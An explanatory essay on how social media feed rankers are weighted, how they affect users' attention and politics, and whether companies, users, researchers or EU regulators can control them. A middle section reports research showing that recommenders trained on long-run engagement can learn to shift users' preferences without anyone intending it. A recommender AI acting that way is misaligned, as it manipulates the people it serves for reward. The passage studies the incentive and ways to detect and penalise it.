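To put the new goal into practice, Facebook assigned points to each interaction. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. With one point for a like and 30 for a comment, post B in the example above would outrank post A by 0.94 to 0.40. But people also comment when they are angry, so the formula gave an argument between strangers much of the same credit as family congratulations.

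Publishers noticed quickly. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to a Facebook official that a divisive article about things white people say had done unusually well. He added that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or see their work underperform.

Political parties in Europe also adapted. Facebook researchers reported in 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to about 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. A party has an interest in blaming Facebook for its tone, but the researchers heard similar complaints from parties elsewhere, including some that had also shifted toward negative posts and worried about the effect on democracy.

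Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. They proposed that the ranking score stop favoring posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook made this change for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it to other subjects if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure the company had adopted two years before.

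The weight of the "angry" emoji has a similar history, which Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in October 2021. From 2017 the ranker counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook cut the angry face to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company set the angry face's weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

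Facebook passes the first test of control, since its managers could reset the goal and did so several times, but it did less well on observing and correcting. Staff needed a year or more to establish what the weights were doing, and the company then delayed some corrections because they threatened the measure it used to judge its own success. Managers kept control throughout, but they were slow to use it and sometimes chose not to. For publishers and parties, the episode was a transfer of power, because one company's change to a few numbers put pressure on them to write differently and they had no say in it.

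A critic of the company selected the documents, and they are better evidence of what staff believed than of what the ranking caused. Facebook's defense was that people will exploit any system that optimizes for something. This is probably true, but it is also a reason to check the weights often.

### What people at X still set by hand

Facebook's ranker of 2018 already used machine learning. X has since handed much more of the process to a single large model. In its notes of May 2026, X wrote, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics." The code X released on 13 August 2026, which included the weights in use, suggests that staff still have more to adjust than that statement might imply.

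*A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists about sixty predictions, each with its own weight, while the notes from May listed fifteen. Antipov reports the main ones. Sending a post by private message has a weight of 5, following the author 4, and copying the link 20, the highest of any common action. Opening a photo or video has a weight of only 0.05. Muting an author has a weight of −58.8, and blocking one −31.2.

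Staff have changed some of these numbers considerably. The software vendor PostEverywhere reproduces the weights that Twitter published in 2023, which give this comparison with the 2026 figures:

| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

On X, a reply used to count as much as 27 likes and now counts as much as 10. The comparison is approximate, because X has also replaced the model, and a weight's effect depends on the probabilities it multiplies. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a paper on how X's ranking affects the spread of false stories, says a platform can easily change these weights.

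X then adjusts the sum. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep at least 25%. A post with few views by a little-known author can move up to about fifteenth place, and another setting gives up some high scores for more variety. Staff have also raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other. People at X chose all of these numbers and can change them.

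The "hand-engineered features" that X eliminated are pieces of information that engineers choose to give the model, such as an author's reputation score. Staff have therefore given up much of their control over what information the model uses, but they still decide which reactions it should produce.

The blue checkmark, which Twitter once gave to notable accounts and X now sells, is an example of this kind of change. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced it through older versions of the code. In 2023 a rule multiplied the scores of paying authors' posts by four for users who followed them and by two for everyone else. By September 2025 that rule no longer ran, and the checkmark had become one of the inputs to the ranking model. Anyone could read the size of the old boost in the code, but the checkmark's new effect isn't written there and might even be negative. To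 find out, X's staff would have to score the same posts with and without the checkmark.

The same is true of labels that a language model assigns. The 2025 code could attach labels from X's model Grok to each post, including "spam", "low quality" and "slop". Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of any of these labels in the code, which only receives Grok's output. Grok determines which posts are labelled "slop", though staff can decide what happens to those posts.

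A learned model can also acquire a slant that nobody programmed. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), the researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that populist and right-wing accounts on X get a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and emotional content. He says a model that learns to predict reactions will therefore favor those accounts, even if no engineer writes a political rule.

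An earlier study gives this some support. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same Twitter users in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than others. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether the platform's owner, Elon Musk, replied to or retweeted it, and whether it was verified. These are correlations from about two weeks of data on a predecessor of the present system.

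Musk's own account gained the most. Among 376 participants, split equally between left and right, it appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. A learned preference may not fully explain this. The newsletter *Platformer* reported that same month that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl outperformed one of his. If so, the owner could change the feeds of millions of people by having one number changed.

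Paying accounts, by contrast, were no more visible than unverified ones in the February 2023 data, although the code published a month later multiplied their scores. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned at the time that doubling a post's score could bring much more or much less than double the audience, depending on the user and the post. Staff who set a weight therefore still have to experiment to learn its effect.

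So X's staff still control dozens of settings by hand. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more changes on 20 October 2026, meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. The company can no longer predict a setting's effect by reading the code, though with a system this complicated it may never have been able to do that well.

### The incentive to change what users want

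The weights apply to a user's immediate reactions to a post. Companies also care whether users come back next month. Unlike a system trained on immediate reactions, one trained on engagement over a longer period can gain by changing what people want.

Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the documentaries a site recommends and 50% of the celebrity gossip. A system trained to maximize only the next click would recommend documentaries. Now suppose that each week of gossip raises the user's click rate for gossip by ten percentage points, up to a limit of 90%, while the rate for documentaries stays the same. With one recommendation a week, documentaries bring an average of 6 clicks over ten weeks and gossip brings 8. Gossip brings fewer clicks over two weeks, the same number over three and more over any longer period. Given enough data, a system trained to maximize clicks over ten weeks would therefore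 learn to recommend gossip from the start, even with no concept of manipulation.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that such an incentive can appear even when designers try to exclude it. In their simple test, a program repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which gives a higher reward now but makes the next round worse. A program trained to maximize only its reward in the current round should always choose that action.

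The researchers then added an outer loop, which ran several copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The training came to favor programs that gave up some reward now in return for better rounds later. In a simulated news service, the same kind of outer loop led to larger changes in the users' interests. The researchers could weaken the effect by moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy benefited from changes it had made.

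In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues trained recommenders to maximize long-run engagement from simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. The recommenders learned to shift those preferences. They also showed that a model of users, trained on past behavior, could estimate the shifts a new recommender would cause before it went live. A recommender penalized for moving preferences outside a range its designers considered safe still got engagement while manipulating its users less. Someone still has to decide which shifts are safe, and people's tastes also change for good reasons, as when a beginner learns to enjoy difficult music.

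Both papers show that the incentive exists under their assumptions, but not that any real feed has acted on it. For that to happen, recommendations would have to change people's preferences enough, the company would have to train or select its system over a long enough period, and the system would have to find a strategy that works on real people, who are less predictable than simulated ones.

The second condition holds at least in part. Google engineers reported in 2019 that YouTube was using a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, a method that can take later rewards into account. X's published formula instead adds up predicted reactions to individual posts, so it doesn't directly reward showing a post now to influence how the user reacts next month.

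A company's testing could still push its ranking system towards changing users' tastes. Companies try out changes on some of their users and keep those that raise engagement, as TikTok's engineers did with their two launches. If a test lasts long enough for tastes to change, a version that shifts them in ways that raise engagement will look better than one that doesn't, and staff will adopt it without knowing why it did better. This resembles the selection among copies in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, except that people do the selecting. Managers could set every weight themselves and still be pursuing a goal that none of them had chosen.

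An experiment on X found that the algorithmic feed changed some users' political priorities and whom they followed, according to Nature Asia. This does not show that the ranker had an incentive to change users' tastes, because one that only predicts clicks could do so by accident. To detect the incentive, a platform would have to run two rankers side by side, one trained on immediate reactions and one on engagement over months, and compare how far each moved its users' tastes.

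## Do feed algorithms change what people think and do?

A ranking algorithm might have an incentive to change its users and still fail to change them. The most direct test is to randomly assign people an algorithmic or chronological feed and compare the two groups. Researchers who did this on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found large changes in what people looked at and for how long, but no detectable change in their political attitudes. Three years later, a different team found that attitudes shifted on X, but only among people who had switched the algorithm on.

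### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on live Facebook and Instagram feeds. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes the study of feed ranking, whose lead author was the political scientist Andrew Guess. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. From late September to late December, a random group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithmic feed. The researchers surveyed participants several times and tracked their activity on the platforms.

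Switching from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one cut the time people spent by about a fifth, which is considerable performative power. The participants were heavier users than most, so the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* compares both groups with the average American user. Those with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time than average each day, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Some of the time saved went to competitors, as Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

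The posts they saw also changed. On Facebook, political content rose by 15%, from an average of 13.5% of the feed. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6%, while uncivil content fell by 43%, from 3.2%. Facebook's algorithm had apparently been showing people less content from untrustworthy sources and more uncivil content.

After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how far apart people stood on the issues, how much they knew about politics or whether they voted. They also found none in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one.

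Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed every reshared post, which cut political news by more than half and left people knowing less about current events, but didn't change their opinions. The other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

The researchers offered several explanations. Three months may be too short to change political views, especially during a heated campaign, and television, family and friends also influence those views. The participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, so the ranker affected which posts those friends saw and passed on.

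### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The result of an experiment like this depends on which algorithm the comparison group uses. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that these changes, which Guess and colleagues didn't report, gave the comparison group an unusually cautious version of the algorithm for part of the experiment.

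Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta on views of news articles and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 41% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of that difference.

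A rough calculation suggests how large that part might be. Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the algorithmic feed and about 4.4% of the chronological one. If the emergency changes reduced the first figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown about 3.4%, and the difference between the feeds would have been about 22% instead of 41%. The real effect of the changes could be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election, or larger, because a surge of false election stories may have hidden some of it. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, so combining their percentages is imprecise.

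The finding on attitudes still holds after the dispute, but it applies more narrowly. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had deliberately toned down, and the usual algorithm might have had more effect. The journal *Science*, which published the original paper, added this caveat in an editorial, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

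The same problem affects a newer paper from the project, which appeared in July 2026. For three months around the election, the researchers removed posts by sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70%, and none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney argues in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that this was a small change. On Facebook, it removed about three of the 250 posts a person saw each day, from a feed that Meta had already cleaned up.

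### The X experiment

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The researchers paid people to stay on either the algorithmic "For You" tab or the chronological "Following" tab. They did not need X's cooperation, because every user could already choose between the two.

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the experiment in the summer of 2023. At the start, 3,759 were using X's default, the algorithmic feed, and 1,206 were using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Some people in each starting group therefore switched feeds, and those who didn't served as the comparison.

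The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who started on the same feed and stayed.

| Outcome | Switched the algorithm on | Switched the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
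| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If the answers follow a bell curve, that shift would take someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. This is a small change for one person but could matter across millions of users.

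Neither party loyalty nor affective polarization changed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these are harder to change in a few weeks than opinions about the news, although another team did shift affective polarization by moving hostile posts up or down X's feed.

### Why an "off switch" test can miss a real effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the algorithm changing whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3%. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organizations were 58% less common.

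People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, but the number of liberal accounts they followed didn't rise. People who switched it off kept following much the same accounts.

The algorithm also changed what users would see after they switched it off. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, some spent the summer with the algorithm and others didn't. At the end, the chronological feeds of those who had used the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

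This could mislead a researcher. Suppose a person's view on some issue scores 50 out of 100. A few weeks of the algorithmic feed lead them to follow a dozen activists, whose posts move the score to 55. The person now sees the activists' posts whether the algorithm is on or off. A researcher who takes many such people and switches the algorithm off for half of them will find an average score of 55 in both halves, and may conclude that the algorithm has no effect. If the researcher had started with people who weren't using the algorithm and switched it on for half of them, the two halves would have differed by five points.

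The 2020 experiment on Facebook was an off-switch test of this kind, because its participants were already used to an algorithmic feed. It measured the effect of turning the algorithm off, which may be much smaller than the effect the algorithm had already had on them.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit this explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Americans who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In a similar experiment before the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

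The mechanism also complicates studies that treat the accounts people follow as a free choice. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the feeds of 18 automated accounts during the 2022 midterm elections. The political slant of these feeds came mostly from the accounts they drew on through following, and the algorithm added only a small shift to the right. But if people choose whom to follow partly from what an algorithm shows them, some of the influence that seems to come from their network comes from the algorithm.

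### How far to trust the X result

The estimates of the effect on attitudes are imprecise because they come from the smaller starting group, in which about 600 people switched the algorithm on and about 600 did not. The rise in Republican priorities could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The combined index is more reliable, with a range of 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, and using it reduces the risk of picking out one chance result from many questions.

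Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed the combined index by only 0.02 standard deviations. This group was about three times as large as the group that started without the algorithm, so a reversal of the 0.12 shift would almost certainly have shown up.

About 85% of the participants said they stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the browser extension confirmed this for 89% of the people who used it. Lapses make the groups more alike, so they would tend to hide an effect and are unlikely to have created one.

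A more serious problem is that people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and the results held. But they acknowledge that a trait they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, might make people both avoid the algorithm and react more strongly to it. Many people on the chronological feed had probably used the default algorithmic feed before, so the experiment may partly show what happens when they return to it.

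The result also comes from one platform in one summer. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of it, and Democrats' views barely changed, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. X has since replaced its ranking model. Meta's experiments are also dated. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that they took place before Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021.

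None of these experiments could detect what happens when everyone's feed changes at once. Each changed some users' feeds and left almost everyone else's the same, so publishers and politicians had no reason to write differently. Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking weights suggests that this indirect effect could be large.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) tried to estimate some of the collective effects with a simulation based on Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. When all the simulated users had chronological feeds, they spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. The model reproduced month-to-month changes in segregation only moderately well. It also assumed that politicians and news outlets would go on posting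 as before, so it leaves out the kind of adaptation that political parties made to Facebook.

### What people say they want

A feed that changes people's views might still show them the posts they want. The time people spend on a feed is poor evidence of this, because they also look at things they would rather not have seen. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues asked users directly whether they wanted the posts they were shown.

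In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

Readers liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it selected were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its selection as a whole left readers feeling worse about the other political side. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm, so it is evidently far better at holding their attention than at satisfying them.

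The researchers then re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. They showed less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side. The test was limited, with only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, but it suggests that giving people what they ask for could make their feeds more one-sided.

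*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch with a different method. The researchers asked 715 X users in 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to each user. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

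People's values correlated moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed, at 0.30 on average. The correlation with what the algorithm promoted from among those posts was −0.15, so the algorithm tended slightly to promote values that users ranked lower. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, the figure for Republicans was just above zero.

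Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, but those they replied to did not, perhaps because they were arguing. Twitter's published weights were higher for replies than for likes, so a user who replied to posts they disagreed with could be shown more of them, and replying to those could bring still more. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the evidence on replies is thin. The researchers had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and about 7% of such reactions were replies.

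Surveys are also an imperfect measure of what people want. Participants may give the answer that sounds most respectable, and economists usually trust what people do more than what they say. But the ranker learns only what people react to, and both studies suggest that these reactions are a poor guide to what people value, at least in politics.

### Influence on users and control of the ranker

These experiments show that feed algorithms influence how people spend their time and, on X, whom they follow and what they think about some political issues. But Meta's emergency changes suggest that people still controlled its algorithm. The company altered its ranking dozens of times around the election, and the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell. Bagchi and colleagues note that, according to some Facebook employees, the company later withdrew the safeguards for the sake of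 growth. If so, Meta chose a ranking that some of its own staff thought was worse for the public.

It is less clear whether anyone at X intended the shift to the right. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects of a feed depend on its owner's preferences. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking posts for attention when the most engaging political ones happened to be conservative. An earlier study supports this explanation, since it found that Twitter's algorithm favored right-leaning content before Elon Musk bought the company.

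If Musk or his staff wanted the shift, power moved from users to the company. Even if nobody wanted it, people at X could probably reduce it by changing the algorithm's weights. To show that they had lost control of the algorithm, researchers would need evidence that X had tried to remove the slant and failed, and none of these studies tested for that.

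## Can users, outsiders or regulators change what a feed does?

Facebook and X can clearly steer their rankers, which their staff have changed many times. People outside the companies have much less power to do so. Users can push an unwanted topic out of their own feeds, though it can come back. Researchers have re-ranked volunteers' feeds for months with little effect on how much the volunteers used them, but they can't make a platform adopt the new ranking. In November 2026 European regulators told TikTok to change what its ranker learns from, but a month later that demand was still not binding.

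### What the "not interested" button does

In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?*, an early large measurement of YouTube's user controls. More than 22,000 people installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Depending on the user's group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, none. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos.

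"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, and removing the video from the viewing history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

On TikTok the same kind of button seems to work much better, at least for someone who keeps pressing it. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on simulated phones. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching every one on its topic and skipping the rest. The topic made up between 38% and 45% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for fitness and sports betting in accounts that skipped everything.

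The researchers then copied these accounts by replaying their viewing records to TikTok's servers. This gave them several accounts with the same history, which they could treat differently and compare. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked each one "Not interested", about the same as for an account with no history. Across all 15 runs, the "Not interested" button worked better than skipping in ten and no better in five.

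Next, some of the accounts went back to watching the topic. In 11 of the 15 runs, an account that had only skipped videos soon saw significantly more of the topic than a copy that kept skipping. This also happened to accounts that had used the button, but in only 5 of the 15 runs. So TikTok's ranker doesn't always treat the button as a lasting instruction. That is reasonable if someone has started to enjoy cooking videos again, but someone trying to give up betting might watch a betting video in a weak moment, and the viewing record would look the same.

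The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kaplan and colleagues' accounts flagged every video on one topic, and few people would be that persistent. Many may not find the button, since TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. People also seldom use such controls. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, a 2025 paper on unwanted recommendations, examined data on 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Half of them had watched more than 4,600 videos, but only about 29% had given negative feedback on even one.

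These measurements also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got considerably different results. Watching a video now influenced the feed more than any other action. TikTok's data on some of the test accounts suggested that the ranker may not have used their explicit actions at all.

Users can avoid personal ranking entirely where a platform offers a feed without it. In the X experiment, about 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed when they joined the study. These were regular users of a site that offers the two feeds as neighboring tabs, so the share is probably lower on platforms that put the option in a settings menu.

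Of the four tests of control, users do best at observing and correcting, because they can see an unwanted topic and flagging it has some effect. They can't reset the goal, since pressing "Not interested" changes the ranker's predictions about one person but not the weights that the company's staff set. Users also have too little speed and force, because they have to correct an endless feed one video at a time. And a topic that someone wants to give up may be the one that keeps them watching, so users' aims can conflict with the company's.

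Finer controls are possible. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock version of TikTok with sliders for how much the feed should depend on a person's searches, clicks, stated interests, social connections and demographic data. The 19 people who tried it liked having more influence. But the mock-up wasn't connected to a working recommender system, so the study can't show whether the sliders would change a feed as people expect.

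### Experiments that replaced the ranking

Some researchers have replaced the ranking itself, which is difficult on a platform they don't own. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that outsiders usually can't alter the ranker, see only part of the data and know little about how the system produces its results. Platforms constantly run their own experiments but seldom disclose them, and have let only a few selected academics take part. A browser extension like the one in the search engine experiment gets around some of these limits by rearranging posts before they appear on the screen.

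In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used such an extension on X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic actions. The extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and up others'.

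People who saw fewer hostile posts became about two degrees warmer toward the other party on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", and those who saw more became colder by a similar amount. Because the effect ran in both directions, it is good evidence that the order of posts can change affective polarization, which did not change in the experiments that compared algorithmic and chronological feeds.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried a wider range of rankings for much longer. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, picked three of the entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025 their extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of volunteers who used these sites on a computer. Of the 9,386 people in the final sample, 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking and the rest were randomly assigned to one of five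 alternatives:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that contradict the usual picture of Democrats or Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected average supporters of both parties to find valuable.
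- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible news organizations of varied political leanings, up to about 15% of the feed.

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a drop of that size moves someone from the middle to about the 49th percentile. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. Some of the narrowing came from people cooling toward their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

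The effect is small and only just statistically significant, but there are reasons to believe it. The researchers chose their outcomes and method of analysis in advance, the estimates for all five rankers pointed the same way, and the result is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Two rankers also had significant effects on their own. Polarization fell by 0.042 standard deviations with "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" and by 0.044 with "Add News".

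Other hoped-for benefits didn't appear. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Even the people who got extra news didn't score measurably higher on a test of news knowledge.

The changes in time spent matter most for the question of control. With the alternative rankings, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's own ranking had already held attention as well as possible, any change to it should have reduced the time people spent there. X could apparently have made its users slightly less polarized without losing any of their time, at least on computers.

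On average, though, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Stray and colleagues suggest that these two may have upset people with bad news or unwelcome ideas, or displaced posts they valued. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization without making users' reported experiences significantly worse, so it looks like the best of the five.

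The experiment could not reach people's phones, where most social media use happens, and about 62% of the participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. It also left everyone else's feed unchanged. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform ranked every user's feed this way, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible, but publishers adapted to Facebook's 2018 weights in ways its staff had not wanted. They might equally learn to write posts that score well for compassion but are just as divisive.

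Both experiments show that a ranker's goal can be changed. A small group of outsiders wrote down a different goal, used existing language models to score posts by it and ran the resulting ranker for six months. So neither the technology nor the public's appetite for conflict forces platforms to rank as they do.

The experiments don't show that any platform will change its goal. A company earns nothing directly from reducing hostility between parties, and Facebook's handling of reshares suggests that a company may put engagement first. The researchers could reset the goal, watch the effects and make sure that the ranking served their own aims, but only for people who had agreed to it, and only until those people removed the extension. More than 17,000 people installed it, but only 3,739 answered the last survey.

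Outsiders have more power on open platforms such as Bluesky. Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that Bluesky separates its ranking from the rest of the service, so anyone can build a working feed for its users. A researcher could therefore offer people a feed with a different goal without the company's permission. But most people, and their friends, still use the older, closed platforms.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

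Regulators, unlike users and researchers, can compel a company to act. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks from their services, including their rankers, every year and take steps to reduce those risks. The platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit, give approved researchers access to data, and offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

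The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules on the largest platforms. It first issues preliminary findings, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission then confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. In early December 2026 the main cases against X, Meta and TikTok stood as follows:

| Company | Subject | What the Commission has done |
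|---|---|---|
| X | Blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data | Fined X €120 million in December 2025 and accepted its plan to comply in July 2026 |
| X | Grok and the ranking system | Opened an investigation in January 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Issued preliminary findings in July 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Issued preliminary findings in December 2026 |
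| TikTok | Addictive design | Issued preliminary findings in February 2026 |
| TikTok | Protections on minors' accounts | Issued preliminary findings in July 2026 |
| TikTok | Ranking of the "For You" feed | Issued preliminary findings in November 2026 |

The fine against X led the company to propose measures to end the violations, and the Commission accepted them, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). But those violations did not concern the order in which X shows posts. None of the cases in the table has yet forced a company to change its ranking, so nobody can measure how a feed differs before and after a forced change.

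The cases on addictive design are only partly about ranking. In February the Commission objected mainly to features such as TikTok's infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The July case against Meta covers infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but also personalized recommendations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*).

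### Why the companies' risk assessments fall short

Under the DSA, companies do much of the risk assessment themselves. This is a problem for goal alignment, the fourth test of control, because a platform that earns money from attention has little reason to report that its feed holds attention too well.

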